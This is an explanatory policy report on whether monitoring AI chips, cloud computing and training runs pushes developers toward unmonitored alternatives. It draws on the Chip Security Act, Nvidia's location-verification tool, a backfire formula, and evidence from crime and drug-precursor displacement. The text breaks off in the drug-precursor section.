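# Does monitoring AI chips, cloud computing and training push developers toward unmonitored alternatives?

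## What is watched in the AI supply chain

Monitoring of AI computing means collecting information on who has AI hardware, where it is, or what people use it for. Monitoring does not itself forbid anything, unlike denial, which means refusing someone the chips, computing or permission they want. Governments often need monitoring to enforce denial, which is one reason people confuse the two. Governments and companies monitor, or plan to monitor, the chips themselves, the cloud companies that rent them out, and, through licences and reporting duties, large sales and large training runs. Critics object that developers who dislike scrutiny will move to unmonitored chips, countries or methods, and that overseers will then see less than they did before. Overseers can already see less than the word "monitoring" suggests, which matters when judging that objection.

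### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw video-game images. To train a model, a developer runs text or other data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. A single chip would need centuries to train a large model, so developers wire thousands of chips together into a training cluster, usually inside one data centre. Many developers don't own a cluster and instead rent time on someone else's over the internet, which is called cloud computing.

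The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of model parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a rated speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would train the model in a little under a month.

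That arithmetic is why computing appeals to regulators. Nobody can see a model being trained, but running 10,000 chips for a month takes hardware that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and draws as much electricity as a small town. Very few firms can supply the chips, so an official who wanted to count them could start with the order records of a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China. Nvidia and most of its rivals have their chips made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which buys its most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon from one Dutch company, ASML. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold a large part of the market for renting computing power.

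TSMC knows how many wafers it made for Nvidia, and Nvidia knows which server makers and distributors bought the chips. But after a resale or two, often nobody upstream knows who has a given chip. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that neither exporters nor officials at the US Commerce Department could reliably tell who possessed AI chips after export. The United States therefore applied its export controls regardless of buyer or use.

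### How a signal's delay locates a chip

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in or near the place its buyer declared. Satellite positioning works badly for this because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Most proposals favour a method that relies on timing a signal, or "ping". Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip export controls, explains this method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, using the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia.

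The check needs a trusted "landmark" server at a known place, say in Kuala Lumpur. The server sends the chip a message and starts a clock. The chip sends back a reply that carries its authenticated identity, a kind of digital signature that only that chip can produce. The server checks the signature, so it knows which chip answered, and stops the clock. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal travels faster. Since the signal had to go out and come back, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for every millisecond on the clock:

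distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

A reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur, so it is not in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres away. With several landmarks, the server's operator can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

Busy networks, roundabout cables and slow equipment all add delay, but nothing can shorten the delay that distance causes. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow reply, or none, proves very little, because the chip may be in another country or in the right building behind a bad connection. The method confirms the location of some chips and leaves a list of others that somebody needs to ask about.

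Estimates of the precision of chip location verification differ. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of chip tracking, gives about 50 miles. Either is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring companies' buildings it is in.

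The method also does not show what a chip is doing. The exchange consists of a message, a signature and a time, none of which depends on the calculation the chip is running. The Action Fund offers this as reassurance that the software would not let anyone see which models a chip trains or what data it processes, but it also limits what an overseer worried about dangerous models can learn. A chip returns the same reply whether it is training a weapons model, answering customer-service questions or sitting idle, no matter where the person giving it instructions is located.

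Engineers have demonstrated location verification on H100 chips, and some supporters see it as a way to loosen denial. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that verification would let the United States ship more chips to countries it only partly trusts. The same article lists geofencing among the location methods, but a geofence limits what a chip can do outside a set boundary, so it counts as denial in this report.

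### The Chip Security Act

No American law yet requires any of this, but the Chip Security Act would. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July, the Chip Security Act was one of three China-focused export measures being added to that bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

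On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for including the Act in the defense bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed from Politico. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and needed only Scott's approval, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Act is likely to become law, but as of 5 December it was still a proposal: the negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

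The other two measures would deny access to technology. One would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation newer than the best chips Washington now allows into China. The other would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines. If all three pass together, it will be hard to tell which one drove a given customer away.

The best guide to the Act's content is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered to the House defence bill in late June. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that is exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Pings through a landmark server would qualify, as would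 periodic audits or stock counts at the buyer's site. An American-headquartered company, or another entity the Secretary finds reliable, could also periodically attest that all the chips are accounted for. What people commonly call a chip-tracking law could therefore be met without pinging any chips. The Secretary may set different mechanisms for different regions and parties.

Earlier drafts were stricter. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), circulated in August 2025, called for a mechanism "that permits location verification" and required licence holders to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or the wrong hands. The June 2026 text calls for verification of diversion instead of location, and it provides that the final rule "may include" a reporting duty, where the committee's March version had "includes". The deadlines are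 also longer. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the first version allowed 180 days and later ones allow a year, and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", because inspections reveal the most when they are unexpected.

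Much of the public dispute has been about kill switches, mechanisms that would let someone disable a chip remotely. Under the June text, nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The section also may not be read as an order to weaken a chip's cybersecurity in any meaningful way, or to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates at least this wording, which prevents the Act from being read as an order to require kill switches but does not make them illegal.

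The Action Fund is also a little too reassuring about who would hold the data. Its page, which concerns an earlier text, describes a system in which companies keep the location records and notify officials only when something looks wrong. Both of Huizenga's amendments would allow, but not require, the Secretary to verify the location of exported chips directly and keep a register of each chip's location and current end user. If a Secretary did this, the US government would have what CNAS found missing in 2024, though only for chips abroad, because the June text exempts chips inside the United States.

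Two other provisions bear on whether monitoring drives customers away. The Secretary would have to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are, and could waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness while enough unmonitored foreign chips were on the market. The drafters evidently included the waiver because they took the critics' worry seriously. The first report to Congress may also recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms, so that buyers get something in return for accepting monitoring.

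The monitoring would require few public resources. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate of the committee's version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the work at ten extra full-time staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, and $12 million through 2031. The Office also expects the monitoring to lead the agency to refuse more export licences.

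### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia has acted before Congress. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it will require "neoclouds" based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a software tool with which customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Neoclouds are newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips, unlike general cloud providers such as Amazon. Nvidia gave no start date.

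Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool dates from 2025 and is free. Nvidia first pitched it to owners of large fleets as a convenient way to map their GPUs, monitor their health and check their integrity cryptographically, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays. It now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as xAI put into a single training cluster in 2024.

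No law required Nvidia to impose Fleet Intelligence, but a neocloud in Malaysia that wants Nvidia chips will have to accept it. Some sellers seem not to mind. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped his customers get approval for their chips. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one salesman on the day of the announcement, but it suggests that monitoring can attract buyers who would otherwise get no chips.

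### What cloud companies know about their customers

A ping can confirm that a chip is still in Malaysia while a customer in a third country uses it over the internet. Only the company renting out the chip can notice this. Know-your-customer rules, which come from banking, require a provider to verify a customer's identity before serving it. The provider must check identity documents or company records, find out who owns the company, and compare the names with lists of sanctioned people and firms. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule for American cloud companies in January 2024, and many sellers already run similar checks to comply with export law. Rudometkin mentions Malaysian customers who had passed background screening and now face further compliance requirements under the remote-access rule. The Department announced that rule on 16 November 2026 to stop foreign customers from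 getting around chip restrictions by renting in third countries.

Providers also record how many chips a customer reserved, of what type and for how long, and how much power and network capacity the customer used. No regulator had to ask for these records, because providers need them to send bills and keep the machines running. A big training run is recognisable in them because thousands of chips are reserved together and work near full load for weeks. A provider can also use the number of chips and the hours to calculate the most training compute the customer could have used. In the earlier example, the bill for 10,000 H100s over 26 days would be enough to make this calculation.

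The records do not show what the model is for. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' data, and encryption can prevent them from doing so. The named customer may also be a reseller. Several of the largest developers, including Google, train in data centres they own, so no outside company keeps records of that training.

### Export licences and compute thresholds

The export licence is the oldest of these instruments and is currently in force. An American exporter of advanced AI chips needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that the law contains no presumption that the Bureau will grant it. Officials can deny a licence, but they also learn from the application who wants the chips, how many, and where they are meant to go. Because exporters apply before shipment, this information covers only what is intended. Nvidia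 does some checks at customers' sites after shipment, and the Chip Security Act would extend such checks to covered chips generally.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or hardware above which a developer, rather than an exporter, must report, register or obtain a licence. The European Union has set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California at 10^26. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall just below the European threshold. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before they start, so they know whether it will exceed a threshold.

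To monitor training, regulators depend almost entirely on developers, who measure their own computing use and file the reports. From a report, the regulator learns that a large model exists, who made it and what safety measures the developer describes, which is more than chip pings or cloud bills could show. The regulator does not learn about training runs below the reporting threshold, or about runs above it that developers do not report. A cloud company's billing records could reveal an unreported run, but only if the developer rented its chips and the regulator had a right to see the records.

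## What displacement is and when monitoring backfires

Displacement happens when a control causes activity to move to another supplier or place, or to change its method or size. The hard part is establishing that the control caused the change. Suppose ten customers leave an American cloud company in the months after a know-your-customer rule takes effect. Three stop training models altogether. Four had already decided to move to a cheaper provider abroad. The company turns two away because it finds their owners on a sanctions list. One moves elsewhere because it does not want to reveal who owns it. Counting all ten departures as displacement would overstate the effect of monitoring, which displaced only the last customer.

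The three that gave up are cases of deterrence, since the activity stopped and none of it goes unmonitored. The four with a cheaper provider are cases of prior preference, since they would have left even without the rule. The two on the sanctions list are cases of denial. If they now train models somewhere else, that is also displacement, but a government could not bring them back by asking for less information.

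### Telling monitoring from denial

Some Chinese firms that cannot get a licence for advanced American chips apparently buy smuggled ones instead. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. A firm that buys these chips is out of sight because it was denied a licence, not because chips are monitored. Washington would still have refused the licence if no chip in the world reported its location.

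Monitoring would displace a Malaysian neocloud if the firm could legally buy and afford Nvidia's chips but chose another maker's because Nvidia's would report their location. Nvidia's new requirement, described in IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), applies to buyers of this kind.

One way to sort less obvious cases is to imagine removing the ban and the tracking one at a time. The smuggler's customer would return to legal suppliers if the ban were lifted, but not if only the tracking stopped. The privacy-minded neocloud would return if the tracking stopped, and lifting the ban would make no difference to it. A third neocloud might return in either case, because it plans to rent chips to a customer it is not allowed to serve. Monitoring did displace this firm, but only because tracking would expose its breach of the ban.

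*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) uses trade data to separate these motives. In 1990, the Philippines extended import inspections to small shipments that had been exempt. Some importers responded by sending goods through special export zones, which were free of both inspection and duty. If they had only wanted to avoid the nuisance of an inspection, goods with high and low duties should have moved to the zones about equally. Goods with higher duties moved more, so Yang concluded that importers were avoiding the duty.

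Nobody can yet do the same for AI chips, partly because monitoring and denial are tightening at the same time. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia was warning customers that a new Commerce Department rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). About two weeks later it announced the tracking requirement. IANS reports that in the same statement it said it was confident Congress would limit which chips can go to "countries of concern". A neocloud that changes supplier in 2027 could be reacting to the legal risk, the tracking requirement or the expected limits.

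### Five premises

Backfire is the case where a control leaves more activity unseen than there was before it. Some displacement is compatible with a large gain in sight. If overseers lose track of one developer and start to see twenty others, they are better off, unless the one was unusually dangerous. To get from displacement to backfire, a critic of monitoring needs five premises:

1. Monitoring costs the actor something it minds.
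2. A substitute exists: an alternative with less monitoring or none.
3. The substitute's penalty, in money, performance or risk, is smaller than the cost of monitoring.
4. The actors who move matter for risk.
5. Overseers lose more sight of those who move than they gain of those who stay.

The burden in the opening premise need not be financial. A buyer may worry that a government with a list of its chips could later use it to cut the buyer off, or that commercial secrets will leak. But many buyers lose almost nothing from a location check, and some gain, because they would get no chips without it. Industry statements don't establish how heavy the burden is. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,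 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could do the tracking. That is one legislator's account of unwritten remarks, and it concerns what engineers can build. The premise is about what customers will tolerate, and there is very little evidence on that.

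Unmonitored alternatives exist for some purposes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 technical mechanisms, notes that a cloud customer can switch to a provider in a less regulated country. But an alternative that is good enough for a small model may be useless for a large one. Ansari cites developers who trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, but adds that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced training. A developer who needs 10,000 of the best chips in one place has far fewer options than one who needs 50. More alternatives could appear, though, because demand from customers who want to avoid monitoring gives providers a reason to offer them.

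Even where a substitute exists, it has to be worth the trouble. If a firm spends $100 million a year on computing and would need 25 per cent more of it from another supplier to do the same work, switching would mean paying an extra $25 million a year to avoid an identity check. Most firms would accept the check. A firm that is breaking a rule might not, because it could lose the whole project if caught. Ansari applies the same logic to hardware safeguards, which need not be unbreakable but should make evasion more expensive than compliance for commercial and non-state actors.

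In Yang's model, an importer weighs the fixed cost of setting up a new method against its running cost. If the new method is expensive to set up but cheap to run, only large importers switch, because switching saves money only when the total duty at stake (the duty rate times the volume of imports) exceeds a certain level. A developer that changes chip maker also faces a large one-off cost, since its engineers must adapt their software, so by analogy the biggest users would find the change easiest to justify.

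Developers who move to unmonitored alternatives may matter for risk in some cases. A sceptic will say that most don't, because they are hobbyists, companies with ordinary trade secrets, or people who dislike surveillance on principle.

 

Selection may work the other way, because an actor with something to hide has the most reason to leave. Ansari separates commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and governments, whose resources and motives differ widely. Because of these differences, a risk-weighted share, which counts each actor in proportion to the harm it could do, is a better measure than a simple count of departures. Suppose that 95 small developers each count for 1 and five large ones each count for 19, for a total of 190. If 50 small developers leave, monitoring no longer covers half of all developers, but they account for only 26 per cent of the risk. If the five large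 ones leave instead, monitoring loses only 5 per cent of developers but half of the risk.

The last premise, about the net effect on what overseers can see, faces two difficulties. First, the actors most eager to leave may have been hard to see all along, in which case overseers lose little sight of them when they go. Second, leaving does not make an actor invisible. Ansari lists electricity use, trade records and physical inspection among the methods that governments can already use, at least to find large facilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats large numbers of chips as detectable, but it leaves open how many chips governments could not quickly locate, and notes that some may be among ordinary computers or on military sites.

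### A formula for the balance

A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. The formula below is an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Let:

- q0 be the chance that overseers see a given piece of activity before the rule
- q1 be that chance after the rule for actors who stay
- q2 be that chance after the rule for actors who move
- r be the fraction of movers' activity that survives the move
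- s be the risk-weighted share of activity whose owners move

Set total activity before the rule at 1. The unseen part is then:

unseen before = 1 − q0

After the rule, the share 1 − s stays and overseers miss a fraction 1 − q1 of it. The share s moves, shrinks to r × s, and overseers miss a fraction 1 − q2 of what survives:

unseen after = (1 − s)(1 − q1) + s × r(1 − q2)

Backfire means that the second amount is larger than the first. Collecting the terms that contain s gives:

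s × [r(1 − q2) − (1 − q1)] > q1 − q0

If the bracket is positive, dividing by it gives the threshold:

s > (q1 − q0) ÷ [r(1 − q2) − (1 − q1)]

If the bracketed term is zero or negative, an actor who moves leaves no more activity unseen than one who stays. Monitoring then can't backfire, however many actors move, as long as the rule makes the activity of those who stay more visible.

Suppose that overseers see 70 per cent of activity among those who stay (q1 = 0.7) and 5 per cent among those who move (q2 = 0.05). The result depends heavily on the other two numbers:

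| Seen before the rule (q0) | Activity surviving the move (r) | Share that must move for backfire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | more than 77% |
| 0.5 | 1 | more than 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | impossible |

With r = 1, the bracket is 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, so the thresholds are 0.5/0.65, or 77 per cent, and 0.2/0.65, or 31 per cent. The second threshold is lower because overseers already see half of all activity. Each unit of activity that moves raises the unseen part from 0.5 to 0.95, while each unit that stays yields a gain of only 0.2. When overseers start out seeing a fifth, a unit that moves adds only 0.15 to what they miss, and a unit that stays yields a gain of 0.5. In this respect, monitoring is safest where overseers see very little at the start.

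With r = 0.5, half of the movers' activity disappears because the substitute is slower, more expensive or smaller. Even if every actor moved, the unseen activity would be 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, which is less than the 0.8 or 0.5 that overseers missed before the rule. By the formula, backfire would require 286 or 114 per cent of actors to move, which is impossible. The second case is close, however. If 60 per cent of the movers' activity survived instead of 50, backfire would become possible once 74 per cent of actors moved.

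The number of unseen projects can fall even as overseers see a smaller share of the projects that remain. If everyone moved and half the activity survived, overseers would see only 5 per cent of what was left. Someone who mainly fears a single hidden project may care more about that share than about the total number of unseen projects.

The formula also assumes that overseers saw movers and stayers equally well before the rule. If they instead saw half of stayers' activity but only a tenth of movers' activity, each unit that moves adds only 0.05 to what overseers miss, and the 31 per cent threshold rises to 80 per cent.

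### What research on crime found

Criminologists have measured displacement for decades, because critics of policing long argued that guarding one street sends burglars to the next. They also look for the opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls beyond the area or targets that a measure covers. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical measures that make crime harder or riskier. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the 574 observations in those evaluations, and diffusion in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall calculation, displacement to nearby places tended to be smaller than the benefit of the measure.

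These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reviewers recorded only whether evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident finding. Researchers also looked mostly for movement from place to place. They seldom checked whether offenders changed their timing or targets, but found such changes about a third of the time when they did.

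Later reviews point the same way:

- *Spatial displacement and diffusion* combined 16 studies of policing focused on particular places, and found diffusion at least as likely as displacement.
- *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covered 43 studies of larger areas, 20 of them in its statistical analysis, and found that displacement was not common.
- Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, gathered 65 studies with 78 tests. Forty tests measured effects nearby, and on average they showed a small diffusion of benefits. The review does mention a study that found modest displacement.
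- *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (2024) covered 56 studies with 59 tests, and found reductions in crime that spilled over into surrounding areas.

Most of these programmes put police officers on the street, who can arrest people as well as watch them, so cameras are closer to pure monitoring. A 2019 review of 76 camera studies found displacement in 6 of the 50 relevant studies and diffusion in 15, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*. Cameras that staff actively watched were associated with less crime, while passive systems were not. If the same holds for chips, a location register that no official consults would have little effect on behaviour in either direction.

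It is doubtful how far these findings apply to AI. A burglar often gives up at a locked door, but a company that trains AI models plans its purchases long in advance, employs lawyers and can buy from several countries. The reviews also count crimes, and a fall in crime doesn't necessarily mean that the police can see more.

Importers resemble AI companies more closely, and Yang found much more displacement among them. The Philippine reform applied to goods from nine Asian economies, so Yang could compare them with goods from everywhere else. Relative to those other goods, the share of imports arriving in the newly inspected small shipments fell by 1.7 percentage points, while the share going to the exempt zones rose by 2.7. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same. The government lost a net $36.8 million over 15 months because it paid for many more inspections and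 lost more duty through the zones than it gained elsewhere.

Whether this counts as backfire depends on whether we measure trade inspected or duty collected. Yang's figures imply that the kinds of shipment exempt from inspection fell from about 10.2 to 9.4 per cent of imports from the nine economies, so inspectors covered a slightly larger share of trade by value. But Yang estimates that the reform gained $21.9 million in duty from small shipments and lost $33.3 million through the zones. Some of that loss may have been legal, because a manufacturer could stop owing duty by moving into a zone.

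A control can also do harm without sending its targets to a substitute. Falcone (2025), in *Does Third-Party Policing Increase Crime?*, studied local laws in Ohio that penalise landlords for disturbances on their property, and found that burglaries rose by 18 per cent and vehicle thefts by 28 per cent. Falcone's indirect evidence suggests that the laws increased homelessness, and that more people then sought shelter in buildings and vehicles. Know-your-customer rules also work through a third party. A cloud company may find it cheaper to drop a customer it has doubts about than to investigate, so a duty to monitor customers can lead it to refuse them service.

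## Drug precursor controls and the switch to other chemicals and places

Governments have spent more than 35 years trying to limit illegal drugs by monitoring the legal chemicals used to make them. A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of the finished drug. Producers also need "essential chemicals" that do not end up in it, and regulators treat both kinds in much the same way. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) points out that some of these substances are cheap and plentiful because the pharmaceutical industry uses so much of them. Hidden laboratories are hard to find, so officials monitor trade in a legal input to limit the product, and tracking AI chips is based on the same reasoning.

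The first American federal law of this kind, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, took effect in 1989. According to *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024), companies that made, imported, exported or distributed listed chemicals had to keep records of their sales, open them to inspection and report questionable deals. They also had to give at least 15 days' notice of imports or exports above set amounts. These were monitoring requirements, but the Act also let officials deny access to the chemicals by suspending shipments and disqualifying customers.

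### What 37 attempts achieved

For *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray searched 13 databases for studies that measured how precursor controls affected drug supply, use or harm. They kept 26 studies covering 37 interventions, and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Almost all the studies tracked figures over time, before and after a rule took effect. Twenty of the studies came from the United States, and 23 dealt with methamphetamine.

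| What governments did | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Regulated retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closed a company that diverted chemicals | 2 | 2 |

The reviewers found three reasons why rules failed. Some rules covered chemicals that producers weren't using, and some reached only small producers. Others failed because suppliers found new sources or routes, which is the only one of the three reasons that counts as displacement.

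The successes could be large, with hospital admissions falling by half in some cases, but they wore off. Effects on the methamphetamine market typically lasted four months to two years, and those on the heroin market lasted two to five years. Effects on the cocaine market lasted one to two years after the 1989 Act, but at least seven after a 2006 rule. The reviewers write that "no intervention is permanent" because markets eventually adjust.

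The count of 14 out of 37 is rough. Several of the seven retail rules count as effective because police found fewer laboratories, even though the drug was no scarcer. The review also counts a federal law and the closure of a company, both in 1995, as separate successes, although they probably both contributed to the same fall in supply.

Nearly all the studies evaluate each law as a single package, which is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in monitoring because the results don't show whether record-keeping or the power to stop shipments reduced supply. The closest example to pure monitoring is Project STOP in Queensland, Australia, an electronic system that pharmacies began using in 2005 to record sales of certain cold medicines. Detections of illegal laboratories drifted down at first, then rose significantly once 90 per cent of pharmacies had joined. A second study found no significant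 change in production offences, but arrests for supplying the drug rose for at least a year.

The increase in detections is hard to interpret. It could mean that there were more laboratories, or that police were using the records to find laboratories they would once have missed. The second would be a success for monitoring, even though it would look like a failure in a table of drug outcomes. The reviewers mention changes in police practice, a growing number of small laboratories, and imports from elsewhere.

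### The disruption of 1995

The best-documented success came in mid-1995, when the US government cut off a large part of the supply of methamphetamine precursors. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50 per cent and admissions for treatment by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

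The price was back to normal after four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests had returned to nearly their old levels within 18 months. Adaptation gradually removes an effect like this, but the temporary reduction is still valuable. If hospital admissions halve at once and then rise steadily back to normal over 18 months, the total avoided equals about four and a half months of normal admissions (an average reduction of 25 per cent over 18 months).

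Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to a highly concentrated market for the inputs. Very few factories can make them, because production requires a large, complex industrial process. They warned that governments might struggle to repeat this success for drugs with less centralised supply, such as cocaine and heroin.

### Cold medicines and imports from Mexico

After 1995, many American producers turned to ordinary cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines. Most of them required buyers to show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a logbook. These requirements resembled know-your-customer rules.

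Because the states acted on different dates, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states that already had a law with those that did not yet. They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. Domestic production fell by less, about 25 per cent, because small laboratories closed most often. But they found no evidence that the quality-adjusted price rose, and no change in arrests or in positive drug tests among employees and hospital patients, so people seem to have bought methamphetamine from other sources.

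In a 2023 study described by Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr estimated that the state laws raised US production costs by between 114 and 190 per cent. Without an alternative source, prices might have more than doubled. But imports, mostly from Mexico, rose from around 60 per cent of the market to between 75 and 85 per cent near the Mexican border, and from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in the places farthest from it. The switch to imports prevented 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that the laws would otherwise have caused.

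The laws still did some good, since methamphetamine laboratories are dangerous and leave toxic waste behind. But the laws probably made production harder to monitor. A larger share of the supply now came from Mexico, where American police were far less likely to find a laboratory than in Oregon.

The Czech Republic and Canada had a similar experience. The Czech Republic tightened its retail rules in 2009, but arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not fall. Petruželka and Barták suggest that the trade passed to more organised criminal groups, which bought precursors in neighbouring countries with looser rules. Canada introduced three sets of controls in 2003 and 2004. The purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by 16 percentage points after the first set and 14 after the second. Hospital admissions in Canada rose by about a fifth after the second set and again after the third. One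 explanation is that the rules drove out small producers and left the market to larger, more capable ones. Giommoni doubts this because other research found that the number of Canadian sellers, importers and exporters was growing, and because US purity fell by 14 points after the third set.

### Cunningham's longer-lasting effects

The strongest claims for precursor control come from James Cunningham, who led a series of twelve studies of 26 regulations in the United States, Canada and Mexico. His team used interrupted time-series analysis. They fitted a statistical model to monthly figures, such as the price of heroin, and tested whether the level shifted when a regulation took effect. The model accounted for trend, season and the tendency of one month to resemble the last. In most of the studies, they ran the same test on a drug that the regulation should not have affected, to check that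 the whole market had not moved.

After the 1989 Act, by their estimates, the price of heroin rose 93 per cent and its purity fell 40 per cent. After the United States regulated another chemical in December 2006, the price of cocaine doubled, its purity fell 35 per cent, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell 32 per cent. Some of these effects lasted up to eight years. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug-policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that the cocaine study was either the most important drug-policy paper of the century or wrong.

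Giommoni doesn't call the study by Cunningham's team wrong, but raises several problems with it. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street, yet the team found that prices and purity changed as soon as the rule took effect. They explain this by a lack of chemical stockpiles, but that would require a shortage in Colombia to change a dealer's prices in New York at once. They also overlooked another possible cause. Colombia's new defence minister, appointed in July 2006, turned from destroying coca crops to disrupting production and trafficking. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent and laboratory closures by 26 per cent.

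The studies also use inconsistent dates for the Mexican measures. Two date them from November 2005, when Mexico began to cut imports of the precursor. A third uses January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to act, and that date coincides with a sudden change in the data. Giommoni found no proof of manipulation, but asks for an explanation and wants future studies to register their methods in advance.

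These objections matter most for cocaine and heroin, where the longest effects appear and where Dobkin and Nicosia expected controls to be least likely to work. The findings on American methamphetamine in the 1990s are much more reliable, because Dobkin and Nicosia reached similar results independently. European prices offer a fairly simple test of the cocaine findings. Giommoni and colleagues note that every country that imports cocaine gets it from South America, so if the 2006 rule cut production there, prices should have jumped in Europe as well.

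### How producers changed inputs

Each federal methamphetamine law passed between 1988 and 2000 left some source of the precursor unregulated, and Dobkin and colleagues report that producers moved to that source every time. When the precursor became scarce, producers switched to other inputs.

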